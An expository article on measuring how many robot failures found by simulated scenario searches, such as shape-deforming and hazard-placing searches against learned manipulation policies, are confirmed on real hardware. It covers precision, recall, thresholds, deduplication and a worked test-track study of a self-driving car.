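# Judging simulated searches for robot failures by how many are confirmed on hardware

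## What does it mean to judge a simulated search by its confirmed failures?

In a simulated search for robot failures, a program tries many situations in a physics simulator and keeps the ones in which the robot's control software fails. Engineers can then recreate some of these situations with a real robot to see whether it fails too. Judging the search by its confirmed failures means counting only those that also occur on the real robot. This treats the search like a medical screening test. The search picks a few situations out of very many, and it can err by picking harmless ones or by missing ones in which the real robot would fail.

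### Learned policies and hardware tests

The software under test is a *policy*, a learned controller that turns a robot's observations into actions. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which use a large model to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, describe the process as a loop. At each time step, the policy receives an image, readings of the robot's own body and the instruction, then draws an action from a probability distribution. The action changes the scene, and the next step starts from the changed scene. Because the action is drawn at random, two runs from the same starting position can end differently. Engineers usually cannot work out where a policy will fail by examining its internals. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation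 of Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for formal proofs of safety, so testers treat them as black boxes, supplying inputs and observing the outputs.

Testing a real robot takes time because somebody has to lay out the objects, start the run, score it and put everything back. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) timed real runs on a cheap desktop arm and found medians of 38 to 59 seconds for four learned policies, not counting resets and scoring. It notes that studies on real robots typically manage only tens of runs per condition. The equipment also drifts. The operators of one "farm" of such arms reported a misaligned camera and objects that wore down during the evaluation. Some tests are too dangerous to stage with an unfinished system. In the extreme case of cars, *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving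 Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that it would take more than 11 billion miles on the road to show, with 95% confidence, that an automated car is 20% safer than an average human driver.

### How a scenario search works

A *scenario* is one fully specified test situation: the objects, their positions, the lighting, the instruction and the behaviour of any other agents. *Scenario search* is an automated procedure that generates scenarios in a simulator to find those in which the policy fails. A tester usually sets ranges, such as a car speed of 10 to 20 metres per second, and the search fills in exact values, such as 15 metres per second.

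Corso and colleagues give the general form of such a search. The tester fixes the system, its environment and a safety property ψ, a rule that a run must not break. Whatever the tester allows to vary is the disturbance x, and the simulator turns x into a complete run, f(x). The search, called falsification, looks for an x such that f(x) violates ψ. Random guessing is slow when failures are rare, so the tester also supplies a cost function c(x) that measures how close a run came to violating ψ, for instance the smallest distance between a car and a pedestrian. The tester sets a threshold ε such that c(x) < ε exactly when the run violates ψ. An optimiser then proposes new values of x to lower the cost.

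In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply this to the shapes of objects. Their search starts from an object the robot handles well, such as a screwdriver or a USB plug.

1. A vision-language model, or a person, picks a few "handle points" on the object's surface. The parameters of the search are the distances by which these points move.
2. Software bends the rest of the surface smoothly to follow the moved points, which gives a new but still plausible object.
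3. The unchanged policy attempts the task on that object many times in simulation, from random starting poses. Each such attempt is a *rollout*, and a pass/fail check on the rollouts gives a success rate.
4. The optimiser keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, shifts a random subset of their handle points and returns to step 2.

The output is a list of deformed objects on which success collapses. The optimiser never needs to look inside the policy.

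Zhang and colleagues vary the scene instead. Their program adds one hazardous object to an otherwise harmless scene, runs the policy, and finds the point on the gripper's path closest to the object. It then moves the object towards that point and runs the policy again, repeating this until the unsafe behaviour occurs.

### What the headline rate counts

Papers on such searches usually report a failure rate or "attack success rate". Zhang and colleagues define theirs as the proportion of episodes in which the target safety violation occurs. Their best-known result is 95.5% for a policy called π0.5, reached within ten rounds of optimisation in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. This figure measures how reliably the program can cause a chosen violation in the simulator. Because the program arranged each scene to go wrong, the figure does not estimate the policy's *nominal failure rate*, which is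 how often the policy fails on the real robot in ordinary, unsearched conditions. It also does not show how many real failures anyone has found.

Some simulated failures are caused by the simulator rather than the policy. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited ordinary benchmark runs and found cases in which the policy placed an object correctly and the physics engine then threw it out of its container at several metres per second. On five container tasks, 40 of one policy's 44 failures contained such a fault, and 21 of those 40 became successes when the same actions were replayed with the fault damped. An optimiser that selects for low success will select these faults along with the policy's real weaknesses, because both lower the score, and it may well select them more often than ordinary testing does.

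Repetition also inflates the count, since a hundred simulated failures may all be the same failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe one.

Engineers who use these tools seem to treat the findings as provisional. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) reports the views of eight participants on Surrealist, a search tool for mobile robots. All eight rated it effective at exposing unknown failures. None was more than marginally concerned about the gap between simulation and reality, but their feedback still included advice to retest on the real robot.

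### Precision, recall and yield

Suppose a team runs each scenario once in the simulator and once on the robot. This gives four possible results, and the letters stand for the number of scenarios in each cell.

| | Fails on the robot | Succeeds on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** (candidate) | a: confirmed failure | b: unreproduced finding |
| **Succeeds in simulation** (simulated pass) | c: missed failure | d: agreed success |

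A *candidate* is a scenario that failed in simulation and that the search proposes for a hardware trial. It becomes a *confirmed failure* if it also fails on the physical robot under a criterion stated in advance, and an *unreproduced finding* if the team tries it and the criterion is not met. The overview *Physical AI* (2026) gives an example of a missed failure, which occurs on the physical robot but not in simulation. A robot has trouble with a drawer, but when engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, the simulated robot opens the drawer easily because it lacks the real drawer's soft-close damper and catch.

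Two ratios follow from the table:

precision = a / (a + b)

recall = a / (a + c)

*Precision* is the share of candidates tested on hardware that are real failures. *Recall* is the share of all real failures, within a stated set of scenarios, that the simulated search flagged.

An invented example shows what it takes to measure each of them. A team simulates 1,000 scenarios, and the policy fails in 40. The team picks 20 of the 40 at random, stages them with the robot, and confirms 12. Precision is 12/20, or 60%. With only 20 trials the estimate is rough (a standard 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%), but the team needs no other kind of trial to make it, because both a and b are in the top row of the table. The team can also estimate that about 24 of the 40 candidates are real failures.

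Zhong and colleagues suggest that a severe collision in simulation is more likely to recur in the real world than a minor one. If that is right, a team that tests its most severe candidates first, rather than choosing at random, will measure a higher precision than the whole list has.

Recall can't be estimated from these 20 trials because they don't reveal c, the number of real failures among the 960 simulated passes. Estimating c requires running some of those passes on hardware. Suppose the team tries 50 of them, drawn at random, and the robot fails in 2. That 4% rate projects to about 38 missed failures in the 960, so recall is roughly 24 / (24 + 38), or 39%. This estimate is very uncertain. Two failures in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%, so recall could be as high as 69% or as low as 16%, even if the 24 is exactly right. The other 48 trials would find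 no failures, which helps explain why most studies leave out trials of simulated passes.

A filter with poor recall can still be useful. If about 62 of the 1,000 scenarios are real failures, 20 scenarios drawn at random would contain about one, compared with the 12 the search found.

In practice, recall is harder to measure than the example suggests, because a search does not simulate every scenario in the set. The optimiser visits some regions heavily and others never. A real failure in an unvisited region counts against recall just as much as one that the simulator got wrong, although the remedy is more searching in the first case and a better simulator in the second. The passes in the search's log can't serve as a random sample either, because the optimiser was closing in on failures when it generated them, so they are probably closer to failure than the average scenario.

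*Yield* is the number of distinct confirmed failures obtained for a given budget. If the budget pays for hardware trials of n candidates, then

yield = n × precision × u

where u is the share of confirmed failures that remains after the team removes repeats. If 3 of the 12 confirmed failures in the example are near copies of others, u is 9/12 and the yield is 20 × 0.60 × 0.75 = 9. A search that returns one real failure in twenty slightly different versions has a precision of 100% and a yield of 1.

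### Ranking policies is a different task

Most published checks of robot simulators test whether the simulator ranks several policies correctly, and do not fill in this table. Ranking is useful because a developer choosing between two versions of a policy needs only to know which is better. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) notes that such a choice often does not require predicting performance exactly. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated counterparts of common robot setups, and reported a strong correlation between simulated and real performance over more than 1,500 paired evaluations. The usual measures are the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which penalises a simulator for misordering two policies in proportion to the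 gap between their real success rates. Both are calculated from success rates, which do not show which scenarios failed.

A simulator can rank policies perfectly without correctly predicting any of their failures. Suppose two policies are tested in the same ten scenarios. Policy A fails in scenarios 1 and 2 in simulation, but in 3 and 4 on the robot. Policy B fails in 1 to 5 in simulation, but in 6 to 10 on the robot. Success rates are 80% for A and 50% for B both in simulation and on the robot, so the ranking is correct. But precision is zero for both policies, because none of the simulated failures occurs on the robot.

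Real data are less extreme, but the gap is there. Hickok ran five policies on 45 matched layouts, once each in simulation and on the arm, and the simulator ranked all five exactly as the robot did. Single episodes had the same outcome in only 56% to 91% of cases, depending on the policy. Hickok's totals are enough to fill in the table for all 225 pairs:

| | Failed on the robot | Succeeded on the robot |
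|---|---|---|
| **Failed in simulation** | 89 | 10 |
| **Succeeded in simulation** | 57 | 69 |

Precision is 90% and recall 61%. The 90% is much less impressive than it sounds, because the policies failed in 65% of the real runs. It also can't be assumed to hold for a search, because these were ordinary test layouts that no optimiser had chosen. The 57 missed failures are more informative. Many came from tasks with a plastic bin that was far lighter in reality than in the simulator, so the robot knocked it out of place. An error like that makes every policy score lower in reality than in simulation, so the simulator can still rank the policies correctly while missing a whole *failure mode*, a group of failures that share a cause.

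Faults in the other direction can also cancel out. When Zhou and colleagues corrected the contact faults they had found on RoboDojo, another benchmark, the order of eight models did not change. But on the container tasks, repairing the engine brought the order into line with the one on the real robot.

Some ranking studies could not have tested whether individual simulated failures also occur on hardware. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues compared overall simulated success rates with ratings from a separate real-robot benchmark. The order matched for all four policies that had both scores, which would happen by chance one time in 24, and they left agreement on individual tasks to future work. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) picked the right winner in eight of nine comparisons between two policies, but its simulated success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average, and it warns that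 neither measure can replace the other. A simulator that ranks policies well in one study may also do worse on new runs. According to Hickok, SIMPLER's agreement with the real order was weak when *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested it against new runs.

Paired trials can also correct a simulated success rate. *Physical AI* describes a method in which testers run a few scenarios both in simulation and on hardware to estimate the simulator's bias, then use that estimate to adjust the results of many more simulated runs. This gives a valid confidence interval for real performance with 20 to 25% fewer hardware trials than hardware testing alone. But the interval is for a rate, and it holds only for the policies and conditions in which the testers measured the bias, whereas a scenario search deliberately moves to other conditions.

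## What counts as one confirmed failure?

The precision of a search depends partly on choices the team makes before the first hardware trial: what to count, how often the robot must fail, whether it must fail for the same reason as in simulation, and how closely the physical scene must match the simulated one. Goel and colleagues published enough hardware results from Geometric Red-Teaming, their search for object shapes that make a policy fail, to show how much these choices matter.

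One of their policies pushes a USB plug into a socket. The search bends the plug into new shapes, ten per round for ten rounds, and simulates 128 attempts with each shape. A search takes half an hour to four hours on one graphics processor. The team 3D-printed two of the resulting shapes, here called plug A and plug B, and ran 40 trials with each on a real arm. The policy succeeded with plug A in 25% of simulated attempts and 22.5% of real trials, and with plug B in 45% of simulated attempts and 55% of real trials. With the normal plug, it succeeded in 90% of real trials. The team also printed a deformed mustard bottle and screwdriver to test a separate grasping policy, and tried each object 20 times. Success fell from 80% with the normal bottle to 30% with the deformed one, and from 90% to 35% for the screwdriver.

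Goel and colleagues compare success rates and do not label any individual shape confirmed or unconfirmed. The verdicts below come from applying different rules to their numbers.

### Runs, scenarios and failure modes

One search on the plug covers up to 100 shapes and 12,800 simulated runs. A team could count the results as thousands of failed runs, dozens of bad shapes, or perhaps one or two ways of failing.

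If each run is counted separately, plugs A and B produced 49 failures in 80 hardware trials, or 61%. The normal plug would score 10% on the same measure without any search, so the 61% is not a precision. Repeated runs with one printed plug also give little evidence about the next plug on the list. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of work on robot hands, similarly argues that claims that a policy can handle unseen objects should be judged by the number of objects, however many times the robot tries each one. Goel and colleagues' 120 trials used four deformed shapes, so they give four data points on precision. Even if all four shapes count as confirmed, the 95% interval for precision runs from about 40% to 100%.

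Counting scenarios is more sensible, but it's easy to mistake what counts as one. A scenario fixes the positions of objects, and Goel and colleagues gave the plug a different starting pose in each of the 40 trials, so each printed plug represents a family of scenarios. An average over a family can hide large differences between its scenarios. In *Failing Forward* (2026), a baseline policy tried to pick up a yellow cube ten times from each of five starting positions and succeeded 2, 0, 7, 9 and 7 times. It failed in half of the trials overall, but in eight of ten from the first position and all ten from the second.

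Whether to pool trials from different starting poses depends on what the search proposed. If the candidate is a shape, the team should vary the starting pose on the robot as the simulator did. Goel and colleagues, for example, drew their real poses from a region that mirrored the simulated one. If the candidate is a single pose, the team should repeat that pose. Precision is then the share of candidates confirmed on hardware. Failure modes matter more for yield, because they are what an engineer has to fix.

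### How often must the robot fail?

A team needs a rule for judging a single trial before it sets a threshold across trials. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe three of the paper's authors watching a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called the run a failure and one called it a success. *RoboSnap* (2026) gives a usable rule, which is that the task must reach the state the instruction describes and stay stable. On ordinary tasks, partial completion counts as failure. Running out of steps or stopping because of unsafe motion also counts as failure.

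The team can then choose among several thresholds. The table applies four of them to the printed shapes. The last column uses Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two counts, at the 5% level, and assumes that the normal plug also had 40 trials.

| Shape | Failures on the robot | Failure rate, normal object | At least one failure | Majority of trials fail | Success at most half of normal | Excess over normal |
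|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug A | 31 of 40 | 10% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Plug B | 18 of 40 | 10% | yes | no | no | yes |
| Bottle | 14 of 20 | 20% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Screwdriver | 13 of 20 | 10% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Precision** | | | 4/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |

"At least one failure in n trials" is the weakest rule, and it gets weaker as n grows. The normal plug, which fails 10% of the time, would have a 41% chance of meeting it in five trials and a 98.5% chance in forty. Zhang and colleagues report both per-trial and at-least-once results from simulation, for hazard scenes tuned on one policy and then tried on another. For π0.5, the violation occurred in 61.5% of single trials on average, but 86.1% of scenes produced it at least once in five trials, a difference of about 25 points due only to the choice of threshold.

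A majority rule doesn't account for how often the robot normally fails. It rejects plug B, although that plug makes failure more than four times as common. It would also confirm every candidate for a policy that usually fails anyway. The result for plug B could also change by chance. If its true failure rate is 45%, a new set of 40 trials would show a majority of failures about one time in five.

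The "half of normal" rule is Goel and colleagues' own definition of a catastrophic failure, which they use to score the search in simulation. Plug B meets this definition in simulation, with 45% success against 96% for the normal plug, but not on the robot, with 55% against 90%. The simulator put plug B on the wrong side of the cut-off even though it predicted the plug's success rate fairly well, since the simulated and real rates differ by only ten points, well within the noise of 40 trials.

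The excess rule corrects for the nominal failure rate by subtracting it:

excess = failure rate with the candidate − nominal failure rate

For plug B, the difference is 45% − 10%, or 35 percentage points. At the nominal rate, about 4 of its 40 trials would have failed anyway, so the shape accounts for roughly 14 of the 18 failures. Subtracting the nominal rate is the most defensible of the four rules, but it requires measuring that rate well. If the normal plug had 4 failures in 40 trials, a gap as large as plug B's would arise by chance about one time in a thousand. With only 1 failure in 10 trials, the chance would be nearer one in fifteen, and plug B would no longer pass at the 5% level. Goel and colleagues do not state how many trials the normal plug had.

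The nominal trials also have to come from the same session as the candidate trials. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting arrangements. After somebody reorganised the lab, it succeeded in none of 8 trials from the same four arrangements. A team that measured its nominal rate before such a change and tested its candidates afterwards would count nearly every candidate as a confirmed failure.

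Most hardware evaluations have too few trials to confirm a small increase in failure rate. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 45%, a team needs about 25 trials each of the candidate and the normal object. For a rise from 10% to 20%, it needs about 200 of each. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts typical hardware evaluations of manipulation at 10 to 60 trials, so a candidate that doubles the failure rate will often end up on the unreproduced list. Testing many candidates also increases the chance of a false confirmation. A team that tests 20 harmless candidates at the 5% level can expect one, so it should use a stricter level for each.

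Some failures have no obvious nominal rate. Zhang and colleagues add a hazard, such as a knife, to a scene that had none. The robot could not have grasped a knife in the original scene, so the nominal rate is zero and almost any placement of the knife would produce an excess. A fairer control puts the same knife in a random place. In simulation, random placement caused fewer violations than their own placement. One occurrence in a fixed number of trials is a reasonable threshold when the violation is severe and its rate under a fair control is close to zero.

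### The same outcome or the same mechanism

A robot can fail in the predicted scenario for a reason unrelated to the prediction. In *Humanoid Hanoi* (2026), a humanoid robot that stacked boxes sometimes misjudged which way it was facing. This never happened in simulation, because the simulated robot received its exact position while the real one had to work it out from printed markers and its own motion sensors. If a search had predicted that a box would slip during placement, and the real robot failed because it had turned too far, a rule based on outcomes would confirm the candidate but a rule based on mechanisms would not. *Humanoid Hanoi* also reports a run that ended when a motor overheated, which it does not treat as a manipulation failure. *RoboSnap* counts a run that stops because of an "invalid robot state" as a failure, so the same event might well have counted under its rule.

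In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) give a worked rule for deciding whether two failures are the same. They work entirely in simulation, shortening long tests of lifts and a wheeled robot while trying to keep the original failure.

1. They run the original test repeatedly and sort its failures into clusters, because one test can trigger several different failures. They keep the largest cluster.
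2. They run the shortened test 30 times and count how many failures fall in that cluster.
3. Fisher's exact test checks that the shortened test triggers the failure about as often as the original, or more often.
4. The Mann–Whitney U test, which compares two sets of measurements by rank, checks that the failures have similar characteristics.

A team could use the same steps to compare simulated failures with real ones. But under this rule, the lack of a significant difference is taken as a sign that the failures are the same, and with five hardware trials hardly any difference is significant. The fewer trials a team runs, the more easily its candidates would pass the last step. Setting a required degree of similarity in advance would be safer.

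Requiring the robot to fail by the same mechanism on hardware as in simulation lowers precision but makes it more informative, because it shows whether the simulator correctly predicted why the robot fails. A team that only wants to know which scenes make its robot fail needs only the outcome. A study can report both counts if it records the cause of each failed trial. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) lists every real trial and the cause of each failure. One of its models failed 23 times. It ran out of its allotted rounds in 10 trials, knocked the object over in 4, and reasoned for too long in 4, while the other 5 failures had three further causes. But "ran out of rounds" describes how a trial ended without identifying the mechanism.

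Goel and colleagues illustrate a failure mechanism for each kind of object: the plug twists in the gripper when it touches the socket, the bottle slips, and the gripper grasps the screwdriver badly. They don't count failures by mechanism, and they note that explaining the failures still takes manual analysis. Retraining the policy in simulation on plug A raised its real success rate with that plug to 90%, which is some indirect evidence that the simulated and real failures share a cause.

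### How near must the physical set-up be?

No physical scene matches its simulation exactly. Goel and colleagues simulated a Franka arm but ran the real plug trials on an xArm 6, multiplying the policy's actions by a fixed factor to suit the different arm. They placed the socket by hand. For the grasping trials, they used one depth camera instead of the six in simulation. A simulated grasp failed if the object slipped during a ten-centimetre sideways shake, but they report no shake in the real trials. If there was none, the real test was easier than the simulated one.

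These differences weaken the evidence from an unreproduced failure more than from a confirmed one. When the robot fails with plug A on a different arm but succeeds with the normal plug, the arm is not the cause and the plug's shape probably is. If it had succeeded with plug A, it would be unclear whether the simulator was wrong or the change of arm had removed the problem.

How closely the real set-up must match the simulated one depends on the task. Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, rebuilt 53 simulated car interiors in a real car, which took up to six hours. Three people who had not worked on the tool judged whether each pair of images showed the same scene, and the majority accepted all 53. That standard suits a model that answers questions about a picture, but it would be far too loose for the plug,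 which had to finish within three millimetres of the socket's base to count as inserted in simulation. Whatever the tolerance, somebody should check the match before the run, because anyone who knows the result will be tempted to accept a sloppy set-up in which the robot failed and reject an equally sloppy one in which it succeeded.

Published terms such as "validity rate" and "validated" can mislead readers about how many failures were confirmed. Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues report a "validity rate" of 89%, but they sampled passing as well as failing tests, and the rate counts every answer that was right in both settings or wrong in both. It measures agreement, and precision could be much lower. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) count driving failures as "validated" if they also occurred in a more detailed simulator. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous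 Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a failure is "valid" if it occurs in three simulators. Such checks can remove candidates that depend on one simulator's faults, but they don't confirm a failure in the sense used here because they involve no hardware.

### Fifty variants of one slip

A search that finds a bottle slipping from the gripper will usually find the same slip again with a slightly wider bottle, or with the bottle slightly further left. These variants are all one failure mode, and counting them separately can distort precision in either direction. Suppose a list holds 50 variants of one slip and 5 candidates that each show a different failure. If only the slip is real, precision is 50/55, or 91%, although only one of the six failure modes is real. If the slip is a simulator fault and the other five failures are real, precision is 5/55, or 9%, although five of the six modes are real.

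The simplest way to group candidates is by how similar their settings are. *Dynasto* (2026), a search tool for automated driving, drops near-duplicates that lie within a set distance of each other. Its developers tuned that distance on about 100 scenarios sorted by hand. This removes obvious repeats but still treats two similar cut-ins by another car as different if their positions differ enough, so *Dynasto* then groups the remaining failures by their sequence of events.

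When failures are grouped by similarity, the count depends on the cut-off. *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026), which compares tools that generate failing inputs for AI models, grouped failures by the similarity of the model's internal activity. Raising the required similarity from 0.95 to 0.99 increased one tool's count from 5,910 groups to 6,590. The two leading tools stayed well ahead at every setting, so a comparison between tools may hold even when the cut-off changes their counts.

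Grouping by label is easier to explain to an engineer, but broad labels merge different problems. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) sorted 4,772 failures by the task stage where they occurred. In two benchmarks, most failures occurred at the same kind of stage, but the usual problem was a lost grip in one and a failure to make contact in the other. Combining labels can instead split one problem into several. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (2024) counts each distinct combination of failure modes, so a slip and a slip followed by a collision would be two entries.

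The most convincing way to group failures is by remedy, counting two as the same if one fix removes both. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) did this for ordinary software and found that nine patches fixed all 57,142 crashing inputs that a common automatic method had labelled "unique". A stricter method, which compared the program's state at the crash, still overcounted. In five cases it also matched a bug's only crash to a different bug, so removing duplicates would have lost the first bug. Learned policies can't be patched this way, and the nearest equivalent is to retrain on one candidate failure and see which others disappear. Goel and colleagues retrained one policy on plug A and another on plug B but did not report either policy's results on the other plug, so it is unclear whether the two plugs expose one weakness or two.

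A team should group its candidate failures before choosing which to stage on hardware, stage more than one from any large group, and keep the ungrouped list.

### Four outcomes for a candidate

A candidate can end in one of four ways. If the team stages it, it is either confirmed or not reproduced. The other two outcomes involve no hardware trial:

- **Not physically stageable.** Nobody can build the scene, or building it would be too dangerous.
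- **Never tried.** The team could have staged it but did not.

In Geometric Red-Teaming, Goel and colleagues searched for versions of 22 household objects that would make a robot fail, but they printed shapes for only two, so the candidates for the other 20 were never tried on hardware. Several plug shapes had holes or thin surfaces and could not be printed until the team rebuilt them from simple convex pieces. A shape repaired this way is a new candidate and needs its own simulated result. Here the simulator had used the same convex pieces, so the printed shapes still matched the simulated ones.

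Merging the last three outcomes into "not confirmed" makes precision depend on the budget. In the earlier invented example, the team staged 20 of its 40 candidates and confirmed 12, a precision of 60%. Suppose that 5 of the other 20 can't be staged and that the team never tried the remaining 15. Merging the outcomes lowers precision to 12/40, or 30%, and it would rise if the team paid for more trials. The estimate of real failures on the list now covers only the 35 stageable candidates, about 21 of which would be real failures, and the 5 that can't be staged remain unknown.

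Readers also can't tell from the merged figure what to do next. A finding that doesn't reproduce suggests a fault in the simulator, a set-up that doesn't match the simulated scene, or too few trials. Impossible scenes mean the search needs tighter limits. Scenes that are too dangerous to stage may include the worst failures on the list, and untried candidates need only time and money. Hardware trials without a failure give at least weak evidence about safety, while an untried candidate gives none.

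### What a study should report

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write the success criteria in advance and that somebody else score the runs. They also recommend matching starting conditions with image overlays and, when comparing policies, mixing the runs within one session so that the scorer does not know which policy is running. The same can apply to candidates and nominal scenes, although a scorer will usually recognise a bent plug. A study of confirmed failures should report at least:

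- how many candidates the search produced, how the team chose which to stage, and how many had each of the four outcomes;
- the unit, the rule for a failed trial and the threshold for confirmation, all fixed before the first trial;
- the number of failures and trials for every candidate and for the nominal scene, as counts, with the date or session;
- the known differences between the simulated and physical set-ups;
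- the apparent cause of each failed trial, in simulation and on the robot;
- the grouping rule, and the number of confirmed failures before and after grouping.

Goel and colleagues report the number of trials for every deformed shape and describe the set-up in unusual detail. They do not report the number of trials with the normal plug, how they chose the four shapes to print, or what caused each failed trial.

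## What does one complete study, from simulator to test track, show?

Very few studies report enough to work out precision, recall and effort together. The most complete example is *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), in which Fremont, Kim and colleagues searched a simulator for situations where a self-driving car drives too close to a pedestrian, then staged some of them with a real car on a test track. The study is old for this field and tests a car rather than a robot arm, but it reports the size of the search, the scenarios taken to the track, the track results for both simulated passes and simulated failures, and the number of people needed for the track day. The closest later robot study, *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026), reports all of these except the labour.

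### The search and the track day

Fremont and colleagues worked at GoMentum Station, a test facility in Concord, California. They used a "digital twin", a detailed copy of the track inside the driving simulator LGSVL. They set the ranges for the search in Scenic, a programming language for describing scenarios, and ran the search with a companion toolkit, VerifAI.

In the test, a pedestrian steps into the road ahead of the car, hesitates partway across and then walks on. Three parameters vary: when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. Each combination of values is one scenario. A run is unsafe if the car comes within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

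The team ran 1,294 simulations, and about 2% of them, or roughly 26, were unsafe. It then picked seven scenarios by hand for the track, two that had failed in simulation and five that had passed. The car made 23 runs, several for each scenario, with a dummy in place of the pedestrian.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe in simulation** (2 scenarios, 8 runs) | 5 | 3 |
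| **Safe in simulation** (5 scenarios, 15 runs) | 1 | 14 |

One of the five unsafe runs in the top row ended in a collision.

Repeating the study today would be awkward because LG suspended active development of the simulator on 1 January 2022 and planned no further releases or bug fixes.

### Precision depends on the unit

Counted by run, precision is 5/8, or 62.5%. The exact 95% confidence interval is roughly 25% to 91%, which is too narrow because the calculation assumes the eight runs are independent, but they came from only two scenarios.

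Counted by scenario, precision is 2 out of 2, with a confidence interval from 16% to 100%. Both simulated failures produced at least one unsafe run on the track, so both are confirmed under the weakest threshold, "at least one failure". A stricter threshold might reject one of them, since the three safe runs mean that at least one scenario had both safe and unsafe runs.

Scenarios that passed in simulation were unsafe in 1 of 15 track runs, or about 7%, against 62.5% for those that failed in simulation. If the simulated result were unrelated to the track result, a difference at least this large would arise less than one time in a hundred (by Fisher's exact test, again treating the runs as independent). So the simulator helped separate dangerous scenarios from safer ones. It is much less clear how well the other 24 or so simulated failures would have reproduced on the track, because the team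 did not choose the two it tested at random.

The 2.5-metre rule also puts collisions and near misses in the same category. Four of the five unsafe runs involved no contact, so counting only collisions would give one in eight.

### Recall needs weights

Six track runs were unsafe, and the simulator had flagged the scenarios behind five of them, so recall among the track runs was 5/6, or 83%. That figure is badly wrong as an estimate for the whole search because the table heavily over-represents simulated failures, which made up 2% of the simulations but 35% of the track runs.

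The correction is to weight each row by its share of the simulations. Let

- s be the share of simulations that were unsafe,
- p be the rate at which simulated failures are unsafe on the track,
- q be the rate at which simulated passes are unsafe on the track.

If the team had staged every simulated scenario once, a share s × p of all the runs would be failures that the simulator had flagged, and a share (1 − s) × q would be failures that it had missed. Therefore

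recall = s × p / (s × p + (1 − s) × q)

With s = 0.02, p = 0.625 and q = 1/15, this is 0.0125 / (0.0125 + 0.0653), or about 16%. The roughly 26 simulated failures would produce about 16 unsafe runs, and the 1,268 simulated passes would produce about 85. A scenario that passed in simulation is much less likely to go wrong than one that failed, but there are almost fifty times as many passes as failures.

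That calculation applies the 1-in-15 rate to all the simulated passes, but the rate probably doesn't hold for those in which the car stayed far from the pedestrian. Suppose instead that the car only just kept its distance in 5% of the passes, that these would fail on the track 1 time in 10, and that the rest would never fail. The missed failures are then 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.0049 of all runs, and recall is 0.0125 / 0.0174, or about 72%.

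Neither 16% nor 72% is a measurement of the search. The team picked the scenarios by hand, so 1 in 15 is the failure rate of five particular scenarios and may be far from the rate among all 1,268 passes. The 16% is too low if the team favoured near misses and too high if it favoured comfortable passes. Even for a random sample, one failure in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32%, which would put recall anywhere from 88% down to 4%.

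If the same 23 runs are counted by scenario instead of by run, p becomes 1, and q becomes 1/5 because one of the five scenarios that passed in simulation produced an unsafe run on the track. Precision rises from 62.5% to 100%, while recall falls from 16% to about 9%.

By the same formula, the simulator catches more than half of the real failures only if (1 − s) × q is less than s × p. Here that means fewer than about 1 in 78 simulated passes can be unsafe on the track. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below that, the team would need to run about 234 randomly chosen passes and find none unsafe, which would take about ten days at 23 runs a day. Choosing more near misses and weighting them separately would require fewer runs if the failures are concentrated there, but the team would still have to sample the other passes to check that they are.

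*HIFuzz* (2023), which tested how people interact with small drones, describes a real failure of this kind. A bug affected the developers' own drones for several months, appearing in about one in seven real take-offs and never in the simulator. A simulated search has zero recall for that bug, however long it runs. Fremont and colleagues gave each simulated pass an average of three real runs, and that many take-offs would miss the bug 63% of the time.

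### Why the track and the simulator disagreed

Four of the 23 track runs went against the simulator's verdict. Three were safe runs of simulated failures, and one was an unsafe run of a simulated pass. There are at least three possible explanations for such a mismatch:

- The crew staged a slightly different scenario from the one it intended, because a dummy does not start, stop and restart exactly on cue.
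- The simulator models the car, its sensors or the road incorrectly.
- The car behaves differently from run to run, even in the same scenario.

Even small timing errors can matter in a test like this. For example, a car moving at 10 metres per second would cover 2 metres in a fifth of a second, which is most of the 2.5-metre margin.

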